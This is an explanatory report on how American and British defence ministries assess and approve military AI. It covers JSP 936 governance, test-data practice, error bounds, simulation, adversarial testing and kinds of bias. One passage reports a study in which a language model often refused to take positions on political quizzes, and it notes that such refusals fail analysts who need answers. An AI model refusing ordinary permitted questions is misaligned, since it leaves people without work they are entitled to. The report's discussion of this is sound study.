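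The British names for datasets can mislead readers of American documents. In JSP 936, developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained a model enough, so it is close to the American validation dataset. A separate team uses "verification data" to check the finished model, so this is the independent test set. The team must keep the sets separate and should, where possible, collect the verification data separately from the training data.

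If the Army bought a civilian self-driving truck, it would have to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the truck was designed for and those the Army expects. A truck that drives well on marked roads may do badly on a muddy track, and civilian testers probably never considered an enemy who paints false road markings.

When AI replaces an existing method, the team may be able to argue that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning that its overall performance is no worse. Suppose that Army drivers have ten accidents per million kilometres, eight by day and two at night. A driverless truck covering the same routes at the same hours has two by day and four at night. It passes the overall comparison, with six accidents instead of ten, but doubles the number at night. For a commander who mostly runs convoys at night, the night figure matters much more than the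 total.

The ministry sets no general error rate that a system must beat. It accepts that engineers may be unable to explain a particular output in human terms, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. If the assurance process leaves too much doubt, the ministry must not adopt the AI. JSP 936 doesn't prescribe a development lifecycle or a fixed series of trials, and it doesn't give an independent test office the power to block a trial, as DOT&E can. Other British safety and acquisition rules still apply.

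### Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each top-level budget organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance and that someone manages the trade-offs between ethical risk and military need. When a system moves between organisations, for example from the ministry's equipment buyers to the Army, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. This rule addresses a common problem in large organisations, where the people who understood a system's limits move on and its users may not know them.

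The officer's duties extend to foreign AI. If the Army bought the truck from an American company, the officer would still have to be satisfied that it met British policy, even if it had passed every American test. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the officer should check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy. This duty is weaker, probably because Britain has little control over how an ally uses the software.

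Each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. The statement covers the organisation's arrangements, so a good one would show that the Army has people and procedures for managing AI risk, but would give little information about whether a particular truck stops for pedestrians.

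According to the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report, 17 organisations had appointed such an officer. They include the three services, the main equipment buyer, the mapping agency UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The report states that these officers do not develop, test or certify systems. They can delegate much of the work to specialists, and project teams manage most risks locally. An officer's name in a project file is therefore not proof that an independent expert has tested the product.

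### How the policy works in practice

JSP 936 often uses the word "must", but in its cover note the Ministry of Defence calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. A system in service in 2025 may therefore have met only part of JSP 936, with the ministry's permission.

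After almost a year, the Ministry of Defence described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training. A minority said they were not yet using AI and planned to adopt the central guidance when they needed it. In every statement, the officers named a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. Some relied on technical experts who helped on top of their normal jobs, which worked for a few projects but will be harder to sustain as the number grows. They also wanted more consistent contract terms, since an organisation with little expertise may not know what evidence to demand from a supplier.

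The report doesn't give the number of systems that received each risk rating, went to ministers or were refused. Its conclusion that governance matches the level of AI activity is based on statements that the organisations wrote about themselves. The ministry promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text doesn't list any.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, gives a less favourable account. It draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies across defence, national security and policing. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety and performance in general, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". One said that colleagues saw assurance as a delay to delivery. The sample is small, but the interviewees' complaint about skills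 matches what the ministry's own officers reported.

Karner and colleagues also report that staff in some organisations had not mapped levels of risk well enough to know how much assurance a system needed. JSP 936 depends on that step. If teams can't tell a moderate risk from a major one, they will send cases to the wrong people in its table of approvals.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the policy's requirements one by one and grouped the difficulties of applying them into eight areas. These include judging whether evidence and arguments are adequate, managing the evidence, and dealing with ethics and human-AI interaction, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary from a news aggregator. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that JSP 936 provides a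 foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. This kind of review can identify vague requirements, but it can't measure how often they cause problems in real projects.

Monitoring after fielding is one of the vague requirements. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", and CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that procurement has not yet made this duty concrete. CSIS also points out that Britain has no separate pathway for acquiring software or AI, so AI projects inherit assumptions from buying hardware.

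The ministry has tried to fill some of the gaps. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. The handbook contains a process map showing which evidence to collect at each stage and when to refer a problem upward. It also has templates for model cards and for "system cards", which cover the whole system around the model. Its content on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote. The centre has also set up a "Model Arena", where suppliers test their models competitively on defence tasks.

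The Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review fell due in November 2026. The November 2024 edition still appears to be current. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff dated 10 June, the ministry's leaders announced a task force for fielding AI quickly and asked everyone to "be bold". They promised a new strategic approach and further work on the legal and ethical framework, and said they would explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to evaluate any supplier's model rapidly. The letter doesn't mention JSP 936, so it is unclear from the letter whether the ministry intends to revise, replace or keep the policy.

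### NATO and other countries

Many governments have published principles for military AI. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists national principles from the United States, Britain, France and Japan. But even after interviewing officials and holding a closed workshop, Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states apply these principles in their faster purchasing processes.

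NATO has come closest to a shared test of compliance. In November 2024, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence, which supports the work. A common standard could save effort if allies could rely on each other's evidence. For example, a British officer reviewing an American truck could concentrate on what differs in British use. Each country would still need its own approval, because allies buy and field their own equipment and have different rules on who may accept a risk.

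The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, issued a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The paper can influence how ministries write their rules, but the agency doesn't approve equipment for them. India has a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces, which bears more directly on approval because it is meant for the forces that will use the systems.

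Australian officers are still debating which standard of human judgement to adopt. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American, British and NATO wording, and its title suggests that Australia has yet to choose. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. All three wordings use "appropriate", which is too vague for a test team to decide whether a targeting display gives an operator enough time to think.

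Public sources on other countries cover what armed forces want from AI better than how they approve it. France's defence ministry published its AI task force's report in 2019. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit that produced an international "Blueprint for Action" on responsible military AI. According to Goussac and Boulanin, China declared in 2017 that it would speed up the "intelligentisation" of its forces, and Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct operations in Gaza. Outsiders cannot learn from any of this who approved a particular system or what tests it had passed.

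The war in Ukraine shows why slow approval can be a problem. The Ukrainian government created Brave1 in April 2023 to connect the armed forces with technology companies and speed up research and operational testing. Russian jamming cuts the links to remotely controlled drones, so Ukraine has used AI to let some of them carry out part of an attack by themselves. Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage of this kind can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. If approval took two years, the enemy would already know how to defeat the drone when it entered service.

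They recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. This would help in Britain, where companies can read that performance must be "acceptable" but not what that means. A single error rate covering both trucks and personnel software would be useless, but the ministry could publish different figures for different uses and keep the sensitive ones secret.

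### Testing evidence and accepted risk

The American process is built around testing evidence, from the required documents and trials to the independent report on the results. The main difference in Britain is that the process is built around the person who accepts the risk. JSP 936 also requires evidence, but the amount depends on the risk, and the most precise part of the procedure is the table showing whose approval a project needs.

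Under the American system, the Army could test the truck extensively and still field it with a serious known fault. Under the British system, a named official would have accepted the truck's risk, but perhaps on little evidence. The British system suits small software projects better because it covers them whatever they cost and doesn't require trials meant for vehicles. The American system seems safer for an armed truck, at least while Britain is short of people who can judge whether a risk rating is right.

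## How is a model tested, and how much testing is enough?

American and British officials have to judge how often a system will go wrong, and much of their evidence comes from running the model on data. An army might, for example, want software to search drone photographs for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The software gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 and flags it for an analyst if the score passes a threshold. In tests, it might flag 90 per cent of the photographs that contain a launcher (its recall) and 5 per cent of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). These figures mean little until an official knows which photographs the testers used and how often launchers appear in the field.

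### The four datasets

In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense separates a project's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to set the model's weights | Developers, and testers checking their work |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust settings | Developers, and testers checking their work |
| Test | Developers and testers use it to measure the finished model | Both, so that they evaluate the model consistently |
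| Independent test | Testers use it to estimate performance in operations | Testers and the programme's trusted agent, but not developers |

Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems. With 20,000 photographs, the launcher project might set aside 4,000. The developers could divide the other 16,000 into five groups, train the model on four and check it on the fifth, then repeat this until each group has been used for checking. When the scores stop improving, they would train a final version on all 16,000.

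The ordinary test set may come from the same population as the training data, such as the same drone flights over the same exercise area. A good score on it shows that the model can handle photographs it was not trained on, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in another country in winter. The independent test set has to represent real operations. Testers build it around existing military scenarios and include unfamiliar scenes and faulty inputs, such as a partly transmitted image.

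Leakage occurs when information passes between sets that should be separate. The manual bars any item in the independent set from appearing in the other three, but two different files can show almost the same scene. A drone that films a launcher for ten seconds produces hundreds of similar frames. If developers divide the frames at random, near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. In a test set with 1,000 launcher photographs, 400 might closely match training photographs. If the detector finds all 400 of those and 540 of the 600 new ones, its recall appears to be 94 per cent, but its recall on new scenes is 90 per cent. Developers can avoid this by dividing the data by flight or location, which keeps all the frames of one scene in the same set.

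Backgrounds can also inflate a score. If most of the launcher photographs come from one test range with pale concrete, the model may learn to detect the concrete. A random split puts the concrete in every set, so the problem stays hidden until the drone flies somewhere else.

Repeated use of a test set has a similar effect. Suppose developers try twenty versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, on a test set with 200 launcher photographs. If the versions made unrelated errors, the luckiest would score about 94 per cent, and the developers would probably choose it. Real versions share many errors, so the overestimate would be smaller. Testers can spoil the independent set in the same way by telling developers which photographs the model got wrong. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps if testers score each new version on the new photographs.

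### From test scores to field performance

The army's independent test set has 2,000 photographs, half of which show a launcher. The detector raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 900 out of 950, or about 95 per cent.

In the field, only one photograph in 100 shows a launcher, so precision falls, as it did when gearbox failures became rarer. Out of 100,000 photographs, 1,000 show one and 99,000 don't. The detector still finds 900 launchers, but 5 per cent of 99,000 is 4,950 false alarms. Precision is now 900 out of 5,850, or about 15 per cent. If p is the share of photographs with a launcher, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

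precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Photographs with a launcher | Precision | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 55.5 |

Perfect recall would raise precision in the field only from 15 to 17 per cent, because the false alarms come from the far larger number of photographs without a launcher. To make half of the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. They could lower it by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more launchers. If the higher threshold gave a recall of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, analysts would receive 750 correct alarms and 495 false ones, instead of 900 and 4,950.

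Someone who understands the mission has to decide how to balance missed detections against false alarms. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack alarm whose developer is rewarded for catching every attack. Training then penalises misses so heavily that the device may raise too many false alarms for soldiers to use it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, doesn't solve this because it gives them equal weight. The department suggests training several experimental versions with different penalties for each error to see what trade-offs are available.

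A precision of 15 per cent may be acceptable for the launcher detector. Analysts who check only the alarms look at 5,850 photographs instead of 100,000 and can still find nine launchers in ten. But the same detector would be dangerous if its alarms triggered a weapon without anyone checking them first.

A tester should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, with the threshold and the number of photographs behind each figure. The report should also give precision for the range of launcher frequencies the unit expects, scores for important subgroups such as snow scenes, and margins of error. For example, with 50 false alarms in 1,000 photographs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. If one photograph in 100 shows a launcher, that uncertainty alone means precision could be from about 12 to 19 per cent.

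### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some errors are serious enough that testers hope to see none. For the launcher detector, one such error might be flagging a marked ambulance. If testers run the detector on 300 photographs of marked ambulances and get no false alarms, they can calculate an upper bound on how often the error happens, though they can't rule it out.

Call the true error rate p. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. Testers find the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

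(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, p, is about 3/n. With no errors, 300 trials give an upper bound of 1 per cent and 3,000 give 0.1 per cent. A bound of one in a million would require three million trials.

The bound means that a detector with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. It doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but if a unit expects to photograph 10,000 ambulances in a year, this test can't rule out 100 false alarms on them.

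A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need roughly 470 trials to support the same 1 per cent bound. They can't delete the failed trial once engineers have fixed the cause, because the repaired model needs its own trials.

Requiring a perfect run also rejects many good systems. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Testers can give good systems a better chance of passing by running more trials and allowing a few errors.

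The formula also assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Most AI models are deterministic after training, and the variation in their output comes from the data they receive, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Running one photograph through such a model 300 times therefore counts as one trial.

A more common problem is that the photographs come from only a few occasions. Testers might take 30 ambulance photographs on each of ten flights, in the same light and from similar angles. If the correlation between errors on the same flight is 0.5, a standard correction from survey statistics divides the 300 trials by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The test is then equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. The correction is rough, and a test with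 no errors gives no evidence of how strongly errors cluster, so testers have to assume a correlation or collect photographs on many more flights.

Even independent trials support the bound only for the kinds of scene the testers sampled. If they photographed every ambulance on dry summer roads, but a fifth of the ambulances in the field will be in snow, the test sets no limit on the error rate in snow. In the worst case, the detector would be wrong about every ambulance in snow and 1 per cent of the rest, an overall error rate of about 21 per cent, though nobody expects it to be that bad. An enemy can also make field conditions less like the test, for example by moving launchers into the terrain where the detector performs worst.

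### Covering a large operating envelope

An autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers can't try them all, but with combinatorial testing they cover every combination of two or three factors at a time.

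The launcher detector's envelope might include four factors with three settings each. The light can be day, dusk or night, and the ground grass, gravel or snow. The weather can be clear, rain or fog, and the launcher can be in the open, under netting or under trees. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, combinations. Any two factors have nine possible pairs of settings, and there are six ways to choose two factors, so there are 54 pairs. Each test includes six of them, and nine well-chosen tests cover all 54:

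| Test | Light | Ground | Weather | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Grass | Clear | Open |
| 2 | Day | Gravel | Rain | Netting |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Fog | Trees |
| 4 | Dusk | Grass | Rain | Trees |
| 5 | Dusk | Gravel | Fog | Open |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Clear | Netting |
| 7 | Night | Grass | Fog | Netting |
| 8 | Night | Gravel | Clear | Trees |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Rain | Open |

Testing every pair of settings, rather than every combination, saves more tests as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but about fifteen tests can cover every pair.

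Some failures occur only when three settings combine. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples, and no test includes a launcher under netting on snow at night. Covering every triple would take 27 tests. Each test also needs many photographs, because even with 100 launcher photographs, a measured recall of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

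A learned model can work under two conditions and still fail under one that lies between them. The Department of Defense therefore advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

Testers also need to compare the test data with the training data and the operational environment. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data. If nearly every test photograph has a close match in training, a high score may reflect memorisation. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, including which features occur together. For example, launchers seen on drone flights over the intended theatre might often be under trees in fog, while the test set has trees and fog only in separate photographs.

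One way to measure similarity is to convert each photograph into a list of numbers describing its content, then calculate the distance to the nearest photograph in the other set. A photograph that is far from the training data isn't always useful. One of a launcher on a tropical beach, for example, adds little if the army expects to fight in northern forests. The manual gives these measures as examples and sets no minimum scores, so testers have to justify their own. Before a war, they may also have few photographs of the enemy's current camouflage to compare with.

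### Simulation

Simulators can create scenes that testers can't find or stage safely. Some run faster than real time and can put a system's software through trillions of scenarios, according to the Department of Defense. The department recommends running large batches of cheap simulations to find the conditions in which performance is uncertain, then running the expensive live trials in those conditions. A trial that the system is sure to pass or fail adds little evidence. If live and simulated results disagree, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulator or its assumptions, which engineers should correct before running the batch again.

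The Pentagon requires accreditation, an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular use. To support that decision, testers compare the simulator with reality. For example, they might photograph real launchers in several hundred scenes, recreate each scene in the simulator, and run the detector on both. In summer scenes, the detector might find 90 per cent of both the real and the simulated launchers. In snow, it might find 88 per cent of the simulated launchers but only 70 per cent of the real ones. An official could then accredit the simulator for summer but not for snow. Testers should also check that the detector fails on the same scenes in the simulator as in reality, because the average detection rates can match even when the errors differ.

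A million simulated trials without an error support an upper bound of three errors per million trials in the simulator. The upper bound in the field may be much higher, depending on how closely the simulator matches reality. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes a framework for combining evidence from more and less realistic tests, using enemy target detection as its example.

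A simple way to combine simulated and live results is to count each simulated trial as a fraction of a live one. If 10,000 simulated ambulance trials counted as 200 live trials, testers would need 100 more live trials to reach 300. If they counted as 20, testers would need 280 more. The choice of fraction could therefore matter more than the number of simulations.

Simulated tests are even less convincing if the developers used the same simulator to make training images. The model may have learned how the simulator draws shadows, which would raise its score in simulation but not its score on real photographs. For synthetic training data, the Department of Defense advises checking that the images vary in the same ways as real ones, and watching for differences between the model's performance on synthetic and real images.

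### Deliberately hostile inputs

A random sample of photographs is unlikely to include the tricks an enemy would try, so testers have to search for them. A tester can start with a photograph in which the detector finds the launcher, then make a small change, such as adding shadow or tilting the camera. If the detector's score falls, the tester keeps the change and tries another, until the detector misses the launcher. Because each result guides the next trial, the tester may find a weakness in a few hundred trials that thousands of random photographs would not reveal. DeepTest, a research tool described in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, automates such a search with realistic changes to brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation.

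Testers can also use fuzz testing, feeding the software random or unexpected inputs to see whether it handles them correctly. In differential testing, they run similar models on the same photographs and investigate any disagreement. This is useful when nobody has labelled the photographs, although it misses errors that the models share. For some models, engineers can prove mathematically that no change to an input within a certain range will alter the answer. The proof covers far more cases than any set of trials, but only the kinds of change that the engineers specified.

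The failures testers find by trying to fool the detector are useful for repairing it and for judging what an enemy could do. A failure that an enemy could cause with a tarpaulin worries a commander more than one that requires exact changes to thousands of pixels. These failures don't, however, give an error rate for the field. If testers succeed in 40 of 1,000 attempts, the 4 per cent mostly reflects how good they were at searching for failures.

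### Testing people and the model together

The army will rely on the detector and the analysts together, and their combined performance can differ greatly from that of the detector alone. Of the detector's 5,850 alarms in the field, analysts might accept 95 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. They would then report 855 real launchers and 495 false ones. The team's recall would be 85.5 per cent, slightly lower than the detector's, while its precision would be 63 per cent, about four times as high.

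If automation bias led the analysts to trust the software too much and accept 40 per cent of the false alarms, they would report 1,980 mistakes, and precision would fall to about 30 per cent. If they instead grew tired of false alarms, trusted the software too little and dismissed 30 per cent of the correct alerts, the team would find only 630 of the 1,000 launchers.

A trial with analysts therefore needs a realistic share of photographs without launchers. If half of the photographs showed a launcher, about 19 in 20 alarms would be correct, and the analysts would soon learn to accept them. They might behave quite differently in the field, where most alarms are false. Testers should also have analysts work without the detector, because the army has little reason to buy it if analysts can find as many launchers on their own in the same time.

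The Department of Defense says that measures of stress and workload are established, but measures of how well people and AI work together are still being developed. It also argues that good outcomes in a trial are not enough, because trials cover so few of the possible conditions, and that testers should find out whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons. For example, one analyst might dismiss a false alarm because the vehicle has no launch tubes, and another because the shift is about to end. Only the first analyst is likely to do well in other conditions.

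### How much testing is enough?

One of the two main views on how much evidence an approval needs is that nobody can test a learned system exhaustively, so officials should limit its use and monitor it closely. The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing of such systems infeasible, partly because developers keep retraining them. By the time testers have completed 3,000 independent trials, the army may be using another version. On its web page about developmental testing of AI, the department calls for its testers to keep assessing systems after fielding.

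The National Academies want a similar change in how the US Air Force buys AI. They argue that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delays, and they favour testing throughout development and monitoring in operation. An official following this approach might first approve the launcher detector only for prompting analysts in daylight, then widen its use as evidence arrived.

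Limits work best when a safeguard can enforce them. In runtime assurance, an onboard monitor checks an autonomous system's behaviour and intervenes before an unsafe action. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the rest of the system if the monitor has been validated. For example, engineers may be unable to test every decision of a driverless truck's route planner, but they can test a simple program that stops the truck at the edge of its permitted area.

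The other view is that when an error could kill someone, officials should state the acceptable error rate and the required confidence before fielding, and testers should show that the system meets them. The American directive on autonomous weapons lends some support to this view because, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, it calls for testing "sufficient to the potential consequences of unintended engagements". Britain's JSP 936 follows the same principle, but neither policy sets a number. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) also argues for rigorous ways to assure that military AI meets technical and policy standards.

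Without a number, an official under pressure to meet a schedule can call almost any amount of testing sufficient. A report of "extensive testing" is much easier to exaggerate than a report that the model made no errors on 300 ambulance photographs, all taken in summer, with an upper bound of 1 per cent on its error rate.

Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose claims-based assurance as a way to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. A project makes specific claims about a system and supports each with evidence. It might claim that the detector flags fewer than 1 per cent of ambulances, or that analysts will catch those it does flag. The method suits either view, but officials still have to decide how strong the evidence for each claim must be.

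How much testing is enough depends largely on whether monitoring would reveal an error in time. Analysts look at every photograph the launcher detector flags, so they see its false alarms but not the launchers it misses. The army could have them check a random sample of the 94,150 unflagged photographs, but only about 100 of those contain a launcher, so a sample of 1,000 would include about one. Monitoring would therefore take a long time to show that recall had fallen. If the detector's alarms went straight to a weapon, the army might discover an error only after someone had died.

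A stated confidence level can look more certain than it is. It depends on the trials being independent and representative, which nobody can fully verify before a war. Establishing one also becomes impractical for very low error rates, since few armies could stage three million live trials.

Limited use and good monitoring are probably enough for a detector that only prompts analysts, because most false alarms take a few seconds of attention. For lethal uses, it seems safer to require both a stated error bound within a narrow range of operating conditions and a tested safeguard. Combining the two can also reduce the number of trials needed. If tests support an error rate of at most 1 per cent for the model, and a separate check misses at most 1 per cent of those errors, the combined rate would be about one in 10,000. Testers could support this with about 300 trials of the model and 300 staged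 errors for the check, instead of 30,000 trials of the whole system. But the calculation depends on the model and the check failing for unrelated reasons, and fog may hide an ambulance's markings from both.

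## What counts as bias in a military AI system?

An overall error rate can hide which kinds of object cause the most errors. When testers ran the launcher detector on 1,000 photographs without a launcher, it raised 50 false alarms, a rate of 5 per cent. If 100 of those photographs showed civilian tanker lorries and 40 of the false alarms came from them, the false-alarm rate would be 40 per cent for tankers and about 1 per cent for everything else. In a region where villages get their water by road, the detector's mistakes would mostly affect the people who deliver it.

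Some people would call this bias, and others a weak spot in the model. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, describes two uses of the word. In the neutral use, bias is any inclination towards certain characteristics, so a weapon programmed to attack one type of tank has a bias that its owners want. In the other, bias is always unfair. SIPRI adopts a version of the second and limits it to unintended, systemic unfairness towards groups of people. By that definition, the tanker problem could count as bias if it put a particular community in more danger, but a failure to spot launchers in snow would not.

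In practice, people use the word for at least six different problems, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

### Errors that lean one way

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors tend to be in the same direction. Suppose a model estimates how many civilians are in each of 100 buildings near a target. If it is three too high for half of the buildings and three too low for the rest, the total is still right. If it is three too low for every building, planners overlook 300 people. According to SIPRI, this could happen if a model treats phone activity as the sign of civilian presence, because it may miss people with little access to phones or the internet.

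Medical systems can inherit this kind of error from their instruments. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, tend to read too high on people with darker skin. A triage model that relied on them could rank some wounded soldiers as less urgent than they are. If testers used the same readings to decide which patients had been short of oxygen, they wouldn't notice the error.

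### Missing data and bad labels

Other problems come from gaps in the training data. A model may fail to detect people in wheelchairs if its training data include no images of them. SIPRI also warns that software for estimating the physical effects of weapons could use the male body as the standard, which might make its estimates of injuries to women and children inaccurate.

Surrender is a difficult case. At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, 15 experts discussed several hypothetical systems, including a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area before diving on a target. The drone would not attack if it detected someone raising both arms above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and SIPRI adds that datasets contain few examples because surrender is rare. The participants broadly agreed that using an autonomous weapon against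 people would be unlawful if the weapon couldn't recognise local ways of surrendering. The systems were hypothetical, so the workshop could show how such errors might arise but not how often they do.

A dataset can also cover everyone and still have the wrong labels. If the people labelling drone footage mark every group of young men with rifles as fighters, they will mislabel hunters and wedding guests firing into the air. Collecting more footage won't help if the same people label it in the same way. An independent test set won't reveal the mistake either if its labels follow the same assumption, because the model will score well by repeating it. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a report on a conference held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the general point that data are never neutral, because people decide what to record, what to discard and how to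 categorise the rest.

Personnel systems are especially prone to bad labels. An army might train a model on past promotion records to pick future battalion commanders. Those records show whom the promotion boards chose, not who would have commanded well. If the boards undervalued women, the model would probably learn to do the same, and it could still predict the boards' decisions very accurately.

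### Stand-in variables

When developers can't measure something directly, they often use a stand-in, or proxy. Fighters without uniforms have no single visible mark, so a targeting system might rely on their phones, clothing or movements. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which migrant workers may also use heavily.

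Suppose 1,000 fighters live among 99,000 civilians, and 80 per cent of the fighters but only 20 per cent of the civilians use prepaid phones. A system that flagged everyone with a prepaid phone would flag 800 fighters and 19,800 civilians, so about 96 per cent of the people flagged would be civilians. A real system would combine several signs, but this helps less if the same civilians show all of them. Migrant workers, for example, may use prepaid phones, share lodgings and travel in groups of young men.

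The use of proxies is older than AI. A SIPRI background paper (2024) cites earlier research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. With machine learning, a model may also use proxies that nobody chose. For example, developers might remove soldiers' sex from the data for a promotion model, but the model could still infer it from their boot sizes.

### Unequal error rates

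A model can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Testers can measure this directly, but they have to decide which error rate matters. Suppose an army uses a model to predict which recruits will suffer a stress fracture, so it can give them lighter training. Of these recruits, 5 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women will be injured. For both men and women, the model correctly flags 80 per cent of those who will be injured and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who won't.

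| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits who will be injured | 50 | 150 |
| Correct alarms | 40 | 120 |
| False alarms | 95 | 85 |
| Precision | 30% | 59% |

Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for both groups, but a flagged man is much more likely than a flagged woman to lose training time unnecessarily. To give men the same precision without missing more injuries, the developers would have to cut the men's false-alarm rate to about 3 per cent, which would make the false-alarm rates unequal. If a condition is more common in one group, no useful model that raises false alarms can equalise all three measures. A contract that requires "equal error rates" therefore needs to specify which rate. For the recruits, recall seems the most important, since a missed fracture does more harm than a few weeks of lighter training.

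### Political slant

With large language models, people often use "bias" to mean political slant. If an officer asks for a summary of a disputed foreign election, a slanted model might write one that is true in every sentence but includes only one party's complaints.

In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise* (2026), the political scientist Valerie Wirtschafter describes repeatedly asking several leading models more than 80 questions from two political quizzes in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly refused to choose a position and was among the models closest to neutral, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had answered readily. Wirtschafter cautions that multiple-choice quizzes don't resemble ordinary use, that small changes in a prompt can alter the answers, and that the industry has no common measure of political bias. Refusing to choose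 a position can keep a model neutral on a quiz, but an intelligence analyst who asks which faction is likely to win a power struggle needs an answer.

### "Equitable" in America and "unwanted bias" in Britain

The Pentagon's "equitable" principle of 2020 covers only unintended bias, so it does not rule out biases that armed forces want, such as a detector's sensitivity to launchers. The principle is less clear about the known side effects of a deliberate choice. For example, a commander might lower the detector's alarm threshold to miss fewer launchers, knowing that the false-alarm rate for tankers will rise from 40 to 60 per cent. The commander doesn't want to endanger the tanker drivers but accepts the extra risk to them.

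Britain's JSP 936 requires Ministry of Defence teams to consider the ethical harms that result from bias even when the bias is intentional, and to mitigate them "as appropriate". For unwanted bias, teams must analyse the data, the learning algorithms and the models. If harm may arise, they must also plan how to monitor and reduce it, based on a sufficient understanding of how the AI behaves.

The British policy, JSP 936, covers physical and psychological harm as well as discrimination based on protected characteristics, which in British law include age, disability, race and sex. It recognises that bias can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. Defence organisations must also create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems. For example, a junior analyst from a farming district might recognise a grain trailer that the labellers had marked as a launcher.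 JSP 936 doesn't state how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so a team could find a gap and decide that it was tolerable.

### The American change in 2026

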